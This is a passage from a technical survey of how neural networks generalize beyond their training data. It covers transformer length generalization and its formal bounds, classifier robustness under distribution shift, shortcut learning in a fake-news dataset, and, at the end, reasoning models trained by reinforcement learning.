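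Addition gave the most detailed test. With index hints, networks trained on either digit order generalized to longer random sums, where carries rarely run through many columns. On sums whose carries run through every column, most networks trained on reversed numbers of more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit numbers, while networks trained on ordinary order failed. The program for adding in ordinary order is much longer, so by the third condition it should need more varied data. When the researchers made long carries as common as short ones in training, networks trained on ordinary order also generalized to longer sums.

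### A counting language and a guarantee

"No short program" is hard to establish when it may only mean that nobody has found one. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, point out that RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so one could not prove that a task lies outside it. They used a related language called C-RASP, in which programs count symbols and compare the counts. Yang and colleagues give a program that checks whether brackets balance and are never nested more than four deep. Writing #( and #) for the number of opening and closing brackets so far, it is essentially

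```
low     :=  #( − #) ≥ 0
high    :=  #( − #) ≤ 4
within  :=  low and high hold at every position so far
accept  :=  within holds, and #( = #)
```

For the string (()), the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets runs 1, 2, 1, 0, and the program accepts the string. For ())( the difference runs 1, 0, −1, 0, and the program rejects the string because "low" fails at the third bracket, where the difference is negative. The program uses the same four lines whether the string has ten brackets or ten thousand.

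Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on such tasks. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer that is as simple as possible among those that give the right answer on every input up to length n/2. Their measure of complexity counts layers, attention heads and bits of precision, and penalizes large weights and strong attention between distant positions. The theorem guarantees that once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n.

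Only finitely many algorithms are as simple as the true one, and each wrong one fails on some input of finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure of every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain. The theorem gives no way to tell how long that is. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP programs have this guarantee for transformers without position encodings, and a version with some operations on positions covers absolute encodings. Both assume a fixed set of symbols, a restriction that a newer variant, C*-RASP, removes.

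### What position encodings can carry over

In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (October 2026) isolated the role of position by studying a single attention head whose attention depends only on the positions of the symbols, not on what the symbols are. They fitted the head at length 20, applied it unchanged to longer sequences, and computed the share of new positions at which it still attended to the right place.

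| Where the head has to look | Relative encoding | Absolute encoding |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed distance back, such as the previous symbol | can carry over | fails |
| A fixed position, such as the first symbol | fails | carries over |
| A distance that grows with the input, as in copying | fails | fails |

With a relative encoding, a head's attention peaks at the same distance whatever the length of the input. This works for finding the previous symbol, which is always one position back. In a copying task the distance is half the length of the sequence, so it is 10 at length 20 and 30 at length 60, and no single distance works for both. The absolute encoding in the table gives every position beyond the training range the label of the last trained one, so the head can still find the first symbol but cannot distinguish the new positions from each other.

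The table has exceptions. ALiBi, a relative encoding in which attention falls steadily with distance, can't pick out the previous symbol by position alone, because the current symbol is always closer. A head whose attention kept rising with distance would always attend to the first symbol, which a relative encoding supposedly cannot do. Han and colleagues' theorem therefore covers only heads with a single peak. Training may not find a solution even when one exists, and in practice it did not find the rising one. With RoPE, the relative encoding most common in language models, the share of correct positions on the first-symbol task fell from 80% at length 30 to 4% at length 512.

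They compared the computed shares with 2,625 measurements on small trained transformers. In the one-layer, one-head networks that the theory describes, 6 of 35 combinations of encoding and task worked on longer inputs, and the shares correctly separated these from the other 29. But the rough classification in the table predicted the results just as well. The theorem also leaves out every task in which the symbols themselves show where to look, including addition and sorting. This is why index hints help with addition: they turn a search by position into a search for a matching letter.

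Longer inputs contain both positions and distances between symbols that did not occur in training. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) tested distance separately by keeping the input at 256 symbols and having networks copy ten symbols after a delay. All the networks were accurate at the delays used in training, 15 to 25, but less accurate at other delays, even though every position had occurred in training. Networks with RoPE did worst, and those with no position encoding did best. Networks without position encoding can still infer order because each symbol can attend only to earlier ones. Training on more varied delays improved accuracy on new delays, but by less than in proportion to the number of delays added.

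No encoding is best for every task. On addition, Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that FIRE clearly outperformed having no encoding.

### How long the training inputs must be

Suppose a learner sees every string up to length N with its correct label, and knows that a C-RASP program of at most a given size describes the task. For each size, some N is long enough for the learner to label all longer strings correctly. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute such an N from the size, because the required length grows faster than any computable function. This holds even for programs equivalent to two-layer transformers.

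The proof uses polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. To test whether x × y = z, for example, the program checks that the string contains y blocks, each with x copies of the symbol z. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string.

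The smallest solution to a short equation can be enormous. The smallest positive whole numbers satisfying x² = 61y² + 1 are x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program for this equation would reject every string of fewer than a billion symbols, so on those strings it would behave exactly like a program that always rejects. If a learner could compute a length N long enough to tell any such program from one that always rejects, it could decide whether any given equation has a solution by checking all strings up to length N. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can solve it.

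This result concerns the worst case over all programs of a given size, so it doesn't mean that balanced brackets or sorting require extremely long training inputs. Earlier work had found computable bounds for C-RASP programs equivalent to one-layer transformers.

Real computers also store numbers with a fixed number of bits. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n symbols gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large. Transformers that round this way can count only up to some threshold. They can check whether a string contains at least five a's, but they can't tell whether a string of arbitrary length contains more a's than b's. Yang and colleagues proved that, for this weaker class, a training length exponential in the size of the transformer is always sufficient.

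Training on long strings is sometimes necessary too. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognize strings with at least 2^p a's. For p = 20, it answers "no" for every string shorter than 1,048,576 symbols. These results assume a learner that sees every string up to the given length and fits them all perfectly. Ordinary training sees only a sample of those strings, so it also needs long ones.

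### From low error at one length to low error at every length

Perfect knowledge of all short strings is unrealistic. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) covers networks that still make some mistakes. A network counts as wrong on a string if its output differs from the correct one at any position. If K is large enough and the network is wrong on at most a share ε of random strings of up to K symbols, it is wrong on a share of less than 3ε at every greater maximum length.

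The proof compares the network with the correct rule as both read the same string, symbol by symbol. Suppose the task is to detect whether a string contains 15 alternating letters (a, b, a, b and so on) in that order, possibly with other letters in between. A network that always answers "no" is right until the fifteenth letter of the pattern appears. The state of the comparison records how much of the pattern has appeared so far. Each symbol either moves the comparison to a new state or leaves it where it is, and it never returns to a state it has left.

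Henry and colleagues showed that any two fixed-precision transformers without position encodings can be compared in this way, because such a network never loses information it has registered. Suppose the comparison makes at most C moves before it reaches a final state and stays there. If the network and the correct rule disagree on a string longer than C, deleting every symbol that caused no move leaves a string of at most C symbols on which they still disagree. So if they agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings.

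With random strings, one has to wait until most comparisons have finished. In every unfinished state, at least one symbol causes a move, so with s different symbols the chance of moving is at least 1/s per step. The theorem requires

K ≥ s × (C + L + √(L² + 2CL)), where L = ln(1/ε).

At that length, at most a fraction ε of strings are still unfinished, and only these can cause new errors at greater lengths. At least half of all strings of up to K symbols have exactly K symbols, so an error of ε overall means an error of at most 2ε at length K. The unfinished strings can add at most another ε, which gives the factor 3.

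For two symbols, C = 15 and ε = 1%, the formula gives a length of 65 symbols. A network that is wrong on at most 1% of random strings of up to 65 symbols is then wrong on less than 3% of strings of up to a million symbols. Lowering ε to 0.1% raises the length only to 76. The number of different symbols affects the length much more, because each move may have to wait for one particular symbol. With 20 symbols the formula gives 645, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words it gives about 1.6 million.

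This is the clearest proved case of in-distribution accuracy securing accuracy outside the training range, and the required length is fixed beforehand. It rests on several assumptions:

- The network computes with fixed precision and has no position encoding.
- A transformer of the same kind, no larger than the trained one, can represent the correct rule exactly.
- The strings are uniformly random. Other distributions are possible if they produce enough long strings and leave every state a fair chance of moving on.

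The step from ε to 3ε doesn't depend on how the network was trained. The learning method matters only for how many examples it takes to reach ε. To study that number, Henry and colleagues consider two idealized learners. One picks any setting of the weights that fits all the training examples, and the other draws random settings until it finds one that fits them.

### More strings or longer strings

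If the training strings are shorter than C, no number of them guarantees anything about longer ones. If they are just longer than C, a guarantee exists but requires an extremely large number of them. In the 15-letter example, a random string of 15 symbols completes the pattern only if it is exactly abababababababa, which has a chance of 1 in 2^15, or 1 in 32,768. No other string of that length distinguishes the correct rule from one that always answers "no".

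In general, Henry and colleagues bound the error at every greater length by

constant / (N × a), where a = P(at least C moves in K steps),

N is the number of training strings, and each step has a 1/s chance of a move. The constant depends on the sizes of the networks, the precision and the desired confidence. To keep the bound fixed, N has to grow by a factor of 1/a. For two symbols and C = 15:

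| Training length K | Share of strings with 15 moves | Strings needed, multiplied by | Total symbols, in the same units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.003% | 32,768 | 491,520 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 48 | 966 |
| 25 | 21% | 4.7 | 118 |
| 30 | 57% | 1.75 | 52 |
| 40 | 96% | 1.04 | 42 |

Doubling the length from 15 to 30 cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of almost 19,000. Beyond 40, making the strings longer barely reduces that number and just adds symbols. Henry and colleagues also proved that the error is of this order for some families of tasks, so the disadvantage of short strings doesn't come only from a weakness in the proof.

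They tested the trade-off on ordinary transformers trained by gradient descent. The networks had to detect a number of alternating blocks, check whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared, or list which symbols had followed the current one. The researchers kept only runs with perfect training accuracy and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. For a fixed total number of training symbols, fewer but longer strings often worked better. More complex tasks needed longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained network made little difference.

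Developers can't yet use the theorem to choose a length. Henry and colleagues calculate C from the sizes of the networks and the set of numbers the networks compute with, and prove that any such limit must grow at least in proportion to the size of that set. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has about four billion numbers. They acknowledge that the theorem can be used to predict how length and sample size trade off, but not to get realistic figures for particular models.

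### When longer training makes things worse

Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues found in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (October 2026) that further training can make language models worse on inputs longer than those in training, so low error at the training length does not guarantee low error at other lengths. They trained transformers with 400 million weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on inputs two to four times as long, using RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information in a long text.

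With weight decay, which is standard practice, the models performed best after about 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Without it, the score peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but fell to almost half that peak by the end of training. This decline resembles that of the transformers that first solved new in-context tasks and later memorized the training tasks. Weight decay sped up the loss of a general solution here, although it had favoured the general solution in the experiments on chaining facts.

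Dropout largely prevented the decline. It sets a random share of a network's internal features to zero at each training step and is switched off when the network is in use. It is usually applied just before a normalization step, which rescales the features to a standard size. Dropout changes the size of the features before they are rescaled, so the next layer's inputs have a different average in training than in use. If dropout removes 30% of a component that makes up half of the signal's mean square, the average is about 9% smaller in training. Applying dropout after the normalization removes this mismatch. Vasylenko and colleagues also designed a version that nearly preserves the variation of the inputs as well as their average.

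They then gave SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, further training at its existing input length of about 4,000 tokens. The table shows scores out of 100 on RULER and on its simplest task, finding one fact planted in a long text. All the dropout rates are 30%.

| Further training | Planted fact, 8,000 tokens | Planted fact, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
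| With weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalization | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalization | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| Variance-preserving dropout | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

The model that scored best at 4,000 tokens, a length seen in training, was useless at 8,000. Training with dropout lowered scores by 6 to 9 points at 4,000 tokens but raised them by about 20 to 50 points at 8,000. Training without weight decay gave the same scores as training with it, so weight decay did not cause the failure in this experiment. Mamba2, which has a different architecture, also did better on longer inputs when trained with dropout.

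Zhou, Alon and colleagues used no dropout for addition because a rate of 20% made results on longer numbers much worse. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the worse results to the placement of dropout before normalization.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which compares the errors of one trained network at two lengths and doesn't describe how a network changes during training. When training inputs are too short, many networks fit them equally well but differ on longer ones. Further training can then turn a network that works on longer inputs into one that doesn't, while the error at the training length stays low or falls.

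SmolLM3's results show that the theorem's assumptions must fail for language models. Its RULER score of 83.5 corresponds to an error of about 16%. If the theorem applied, the error on longer texts would stay below about 50%, but at 8,000 tokens it was 99%. Natural text is far from the random strings the theorem assumes, and nobody knows the critical length for a language task or whether a transformer can represent the correct rule exactly. In the simpler case of addition, all ten networks were perfect on new sums of up to 40 digits, so under the theorem's assumptions all should have been nearly perfect at 100 digits. But they used position encodings, which the theorem excludes, and the columns, hints and carries of a written sum are not random symbols.

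## Image and text classifiers on data from a new source

The earlier bound, which adds in-distribution error to a distance between the two distributions, has a classical version for classifiers. Shai Ben-David and colleagues were the first to prove one. Imagine that the courier company has a classifier that predicts whether a delivery will be late. It trained the classifier in one city and wants to use it in another. The bound is

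error in the new city ≤ error in the old city + d + λ.

The joint term λ is the lowest total error, old city plus new city, that any single classifier of the same kind can achieve. The distance d is the largest difference between the two cities in how often a pair of classifiers disagree, over all possible pairs.

The proof compares the company's classifier with a reference, the classifier with the lowest total error. Wherever the company's classifier is wrong in the new city, either the reference is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d higher in the new city than in the old one. In the old city, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and d gives the bound.

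The bound usually guarantees little, as an example with invented numbers shows. The company's classifier is wrong on 4% of trips in the old city. The reference is wrong on 2% there and 3% in the new city, so λ is 5%. Some pair of classifiers disagrees on 10% of trips in the old city and 50% in the new one, so d is 40%. The bound is then 49%, barely below the 50% error rate of a coin toss. Cutting the classifier's error in the old city to 1% lowers the bound only to 46%. The bound is even looser if the network is flexible enough to learn to tell the two cities' trips apart, because some pair of classifiers would then agree on every trip in the old city and on none in the new one, and d would be 100%.

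The actual error in the new city might still be 5%, because the bound is only an upper limit. We also can't tell from the bound which of two classifiers would do better there. Calculating λ requires correct labels for data from the new city, which the company may not have.

### A straight line across thousands of models

Measured accuracies are far more regular than the bound requires. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on images from its training source and from a new one. When they plotted the models' accuracy on the new source against their accuracy on the training source, the points lay close to a straight line for many pairs of sources. In those cases, a model's accuracy on the training source could be used to predict its accuracy on the new one, which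 was often much lower.

| Training source | New source | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | a newly collected version, ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | cameras in other places | 0.881 for pretrained models, 0.536 for others |
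| CIFAR-10 | the same kind of photographs with random noise added | 0.44 |

Changing a network's size, training it for longer, or training it on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 images moved its point along the same line.

The axes of these plots are stretched, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a line in plain percentages would have to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy to a score z, the number for which Φ(z) equals the accuracy, where Φ is the normal probability used earlier. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84.1% becomes 1. In one of their simulations, the line had a slope of 0.7 and passed through zero, which gives these values:

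| Accuracy on old source | z | 0.7 × z | Accuracy on new source | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 1 | 0.7 | 75.8% | 8.3 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1.4 | 91.9% | 5.8 |
| 99.87% | 3 | 2.1 | 98.2% | 1.7 |

A slope below 1 means that progress on the old source carries over only partly to the new one. Between the last two rows, the error shrinks by a factor of 17 on the old source and 4.5 on the new one. The gap in percentage points also narrows towards the top of the line, so a small gap doesn't show that a model handles the change better than others on the same line.

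Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified model of two classes, each a round cloud of points. In this model, a linear classifier's z is its signal divided by its noise. If the new source multiplies every classifier's signal by α and noise by γ, it multiplies every classifier's z by α/γ. The new source may also move the clouds in a random direction. With many features, that direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the move barely changes z.

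The explanation assumes that the noise changes in size but not in shape. Ordinary random noise affects every pixel equally, whereas photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. When the researchers tested the assumption by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The pattern also did not hold on Camelyon17, where models detect breast cancer in tissue images and the new source is another hospital, which stains and photographs tissue differently. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital.

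### Why a trend is not a threshold

Even a perfect linear fit would only predict accuracy on the new source from accuracy on the old one, without giving a threshold above which models begin to succeed on the new source. With the slope of 0.7, a model needs 99.1% accuracy on the old source to reach 95% on the new one, and 99.96% to reach 99%. Another new source would have a different line, so the accuracies needed would also differ.

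Fitting the line also requires labelled examples from the new source, and anyone who has those can measure a model's accuracy directly. Agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer, can be measured without labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* describes earlier work by Baek and colleagues, who found that where accuracy follows a line, agreement does too, so agreement can be used to predict accuracy. On two changes of source in *ODP-Bench* (2025), predictions based on agreement had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with actual performance.

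Estimating accuracy from agreement between models is least reliable when the training data contains a shortcut, which is also when a warning would be most useful. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that in this case the points formed a moon shape instead of a line, and the agreement points lay above the accuracy points. Two models that use the same shortcut can agree with each other and both be wrong.

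### Accuracy above the line

If most models lie on a line, the interesting ones are those above it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls the vertical distance effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new source − accuracy the line predicts.

Models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2. CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions, lost about 6. Suppose a CLIP model scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNet-V2. If the line fitted to standard ImageNet models' scores on the two test sets predicts 63% on ImageNet-V2, the CLIP model's effective robustness is the difference between 69% and 63%, or 6 points.

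A change to a model can raise its effective robustness by making the model worse. Suppose the change lowers accuracy from 75% to 50% on the original source and from 63% to 45% on the new one. If the line predicts 38% on the new source for a model that scores 50% on the original, effective robustness is now 7 points, although accuracy on the new source fell by 18 points. The 2020 paper therefore also compares accuracy on the new source before and after the change. It found few models that gained on both measures and none that gained much on both.

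CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons for its advantage. They ruled out the size of the training set because earlier experiments had shown that more images from the same source only move a model along the line. To test the role of language, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same line.

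They then ran the comparison in the other direction, starting from a varied collection of 15 million captioned images. They labeled the images by searching the captions for class names, then trained a network on the images and labels without a language model. It performed about as well as a network trained with CLIP's method. The wording of the prompts at test time and CLIP's loss function also contributed little. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a more diverse training distribution.

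The diversity might help because varied photographs teach a network what a dog looks like in any style, or simply because the collection contains drawings of dogs. An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that it still did well. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were drawings, paintings or similar renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

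They labelled 19,000 images from the collection by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and extracted 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained only on these did noticeably worse on renditions. They set the classifier to 98% precision, so roughly a million of the extracted images may not have been plain photographs, and the drop in performance could be larger without them. A good part of CLIP's success on renditions therefore came from having similar images in its training data.

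Two later comparisons support the view that training data matters, but make the role of its size less clear. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 image models and found that models trained on images and text were fairly robust to changes of style. They also call training set size a major driver of most of the qualities they measured. But they compared ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories with a version that has about 21,000, which is more varied as well as larger. They also measured robustness as accuracy on the new images divided by ordinary accuracy. That ratio can rise without any effective robustness, as in the table with slope 0.7, where it goes from 0.90 to 0.98 along a single line.

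*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 kinds of change, such as snow or a cartoon style, at five strengths. The ranking of the classifiers depended on both the kind and the strength of the change, so the best classifier in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow. Networks pretrained without labels lost less accuracy than networks pretrained with labels on a larger dataset, so the training method mattered as well as the amount of data.

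### When the higher score belongs to the worse classifier

A simple case shows how the line can disappear or even slope downwards. Some photographs show water birds and others land birds. One classifier goes by the bird's shape and is right 90% of the time anywhere. Another goes by the background, water or land. In the new source, backgrounds are random, so the second classifier is right only 50% of the time. What the in-distribution scores reveal depends on how often background and bird match in the training source:

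- If they match in 80% of photographs, the shape classifier is better on both sources.
- If they match in 90%, the two have equal in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy on the new source.
- If they match in 95%, the background classifier scores higher in-distribution and is much worse on the new source.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call the middle case underspecification. One example is the ten addition networks that performed equally well at 40 digits but differed at 100. Similarly, copies of BERT, an early transformer for text, trained with different random seeds scored about the same on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, but their scores varied widely on a test designed to expose shallow rules.

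In the last case, the training objective favours the wrong model. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this misspecification, and in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* they looked for it in the cancer images of Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, more passes slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. They also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These covered a wider range, and their accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

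Earlier studies had almost never reported that accuracy on new data falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. Teney and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared from their own results when they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The plot then showed a vertical band, with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy and widely different accuracy at the new hospital. Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy has the same effect, because it discards models that lose a little of that accuracy but gain more on other data. For one benchmark they cite, its creators had tuned every method until it scored 98–99% in-distribution, and then reported finding no correlation.

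The researchers found falling patterns in four of five further datasets. In one, a small language model sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, and the new data came from a different period. Another was a bird dataset much like the example above, built with misleading backgrounds. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to say how common such cases are. They informally expect small changes of source to give a rising line, larger ones to give no clear trend or a falling one, and extreme ones to leave every model with low accuracy.

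### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Memorizing errors in the training labels can also reverse the relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on a new source. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned over 400 networks to classify the contents of satellite images, using training data in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the answer. With correct labels, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the new source. With label noise at a rate of 50%, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on the new source if they had fitted every noisy label. Among networks that stopped short of a perfect fit, the relationship stayed positive but was weaker.

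A network can't fit a wrong label using what the image shows, so it has to memorize the label using irrelevant features that set that image apart. Each memorized label can add a little weight to such features. Their effects mostly cancel out on familiar data, but many of these features can shift at once in data from a new source, and their effects may then no longer cancel.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with two classes. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 1 to each of k irrelevant features, and the new source moves each by 0.2 on average in the harmful direction, with random variation of size 1. If the classifier puts an input in the first class by a margin of at most 10, the chance that the shift overturns this answer is at least

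1 − e^(−Γ), with Γ = k × (0.2 − 10/k)² / 2.

For k = 100 this is 39%, and for k = 400 it is 99.8%. The harmful push grows in proportion to k, but the random variation grows only with the square root of k.

More training data can therefore lower accuracy on the new source. If 1% of labels are wrong, a set of 10,000 examples has 100 errors to memorize and a set of a million has 10,000. In the researchers' experiments with linear classifiers, larger training sets always raised in-distribution accuracy, but when labels were noisy they lowered accuracy on the new source. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, more data had raised both accuracies together along the line. With the satellite images, wrong labels reversed the trend only when the shortcut was also present.

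### What an average can hide

As models improve, their accuracy on a whole dataset can rise even while their accuracy on most of its images falls. If better models gain 20 points on 23% of the images and lose 2 points on the other 77%, their overall accuracy still rises by about 3 points.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used a program to select groups of new-source images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution and new-source accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 in a selected group of 55,000 (77%). For photographs from a new wildlife camera, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 in a selected group of 1,000, about a sixth of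 the total.

A program searching for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the researchers tested each group of images on models that had not been used to select it. Randomly chosen groups of the same size still had a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the groups with negative correlations are not just collections of hard or mislabelled images. In one dataset of photographs and sketches, the program found only a small group with a negative correlation, about 6% of the images.

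It is less clear what the X-ray group has in common. Salaudeen and colleagues point to patients with certain conditions around the lungs, but the relevant label was only modestly more common in the group (68%) than overall (61%). A hospital could not easily have recognized these patients beforehand.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on data from a new source is partly a product of which datasets researchers use. Many popular datasets contain no change that makes a shortcut harmful, so a model doesn't lose accuracy by relying on one. If so, the many linear relationships found so far are weak evidence about how models will perform on a new source where a shortcut stops working.

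### A fake-news detector that learned house style

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles on which published detectors routinely score above 0.98. The score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged articles that are fake, with recall R, the share of fake articles that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

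All the genuine articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label scored a perfect 1.000, because genuine and fake articles never shared a label. The tag "(Reuters)" appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. About 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

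When Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicates, the score of a simple text-only classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The classifier still scored 0.926 without the 1,000 words it relied on most, and 0.933 when trained on just 543 articles. Its strongest signs of a genuine article were agency habits such as "said" and the names of weekdays, while its strongest signs of a fake one were web-publishing phrases such as "featured image". Banning a list of words could not remove the shortcut, because the classifier relied on the publisher's whole style of writing.

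Verma then compared a simple classifier, which adds up weights for words and pairs of words, with DistilBERT, a small transformer with 66 million weights. In one test, Verma trained both on articles about some subjects, mainly US politics, and tested them on articles from the same collection about other subjects, including world news. A second test used LIAR, a separate set of 1,267 short political statements that the site PolitiFact had fact-checked.

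| Test | Simple classifier | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and publishers, F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 |
| New subjects, F1 as the detector would run | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| New subjects, F1 with the usual share of fake articles | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| LIAR, chance of ranking a false statement above a true one | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The second and third rows differ because F1 depends on the share of articles that are fake. That share was 46% in the ordinary test but only 12% among the new subjects, so Verma also calculated the score with the share restored to 46%. This makes the comparison fairer, but it overstates how well the transformer works. At that share, a detector that labeled every article fake would score 0.63, not far below the transformer's 0.69. The transformer came close to doing this, since it flagged nearly all the fake articles and about 77% of the genuine ones, whereas the simple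 classifier flagged only about 5% of the genuine ones.

The transformer's scores still ranked fake articles above genuine ones much better than chance. With the best cut-off, its F1 would have been 0.80 instead of 0.26, but finding that cut-off requires labelled articles on the new subjects. About 60% of its training articles were fake, so the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues describe could have contributed to the low F1. Verma did not test for this.

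The in-distribution results showed no sign of this failure. The transformer scored 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training subjects. Across all five random seeds that Verma tried, its scores were near perfect on familiar subjects but averaged 0.26 on new ones. Testing on later articles from the same publishers would not have revealed the problem either. The transformer scored 0.992 on those articles and the simple classifier 0.977, presumably because house style hardly changes in a year or two.

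On LIAR, both classifiers scored close to 0.5, the score for random ranking, and always answering "true" would have been right more often than either. The simple classifier had learned a version of the shortcut that carried over to new subjects but not to new publishers, so its 0.94 on new subjects was not evidence that it could recognize false claims. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles average 415, and this difference in length may also have contributed to the failure.

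The training data contained no fake Reuters articles and no genuine articles from the flagged outlets, so they could not separate the two rules, as with the pictures in which every red object was a square. A more powerful model fits the easier rule more closely. Verma tested only one small transformer, with standard settings, so larger models may do better.

### When the old score can be trusted

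In-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy on a new source when the qualities that make one model better than another on the old source also help on the new one. This is reasonable to expect when the new dataset is collected by the same procedure, and Miller and colleagues found their closest linear fits between the two accuracies on such datasets. The prediction is less reliable when the right answer in the old source correlates with a publisher, a hospital's staining method or a background, because that correlation may not hold in the new source. Memorized label errors make the prediction less reliable still.

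Some warning signs are visible in the old data. Verma recommends training a classifier on the metadata alone, and another on 1% or 2% of the examples. If either does almost as well as the full model, the data probably contains an easy shortcut. Holding out whole subjects or publishers is a harder test than holding out random articles, but it reveals only shortcuts that fail on the held-out part.

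Labelled examples from the new source are a better check. About 400 chosen at random are enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy there to within five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Large failures show up with far fewer examples. Given just 20 genuine articles on the new subjects, the transformer would have classified about 15 as fake.

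## Language models on harder and unfamiliar reasoning problems

Testing a model on unfamiliar problems requires knowing what it was trained on, and for large language models only the developers know that. A hard puzzle may be new to the model, or its solution may have appeared on a web page in the training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *At the Edge of Understanding* that even defining out-of-distribution data is challenging for models trained on so much text. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from small models that researchers train from scratch on problems they generate themselves.

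Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the choices that led to right answers more likely. Often nobody checks the steps, so a model could learn a method that works only on problems like those in training.

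### Following a chain to its end

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, using a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, then names a starting point. If the chains are A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S and the starting point is B, the right answer is D. The network writes one point after another and stops when it reaches the end of either chain, D or S. D earns a reward of 1 and S earns 0, so guessing earns 0.5 on average.

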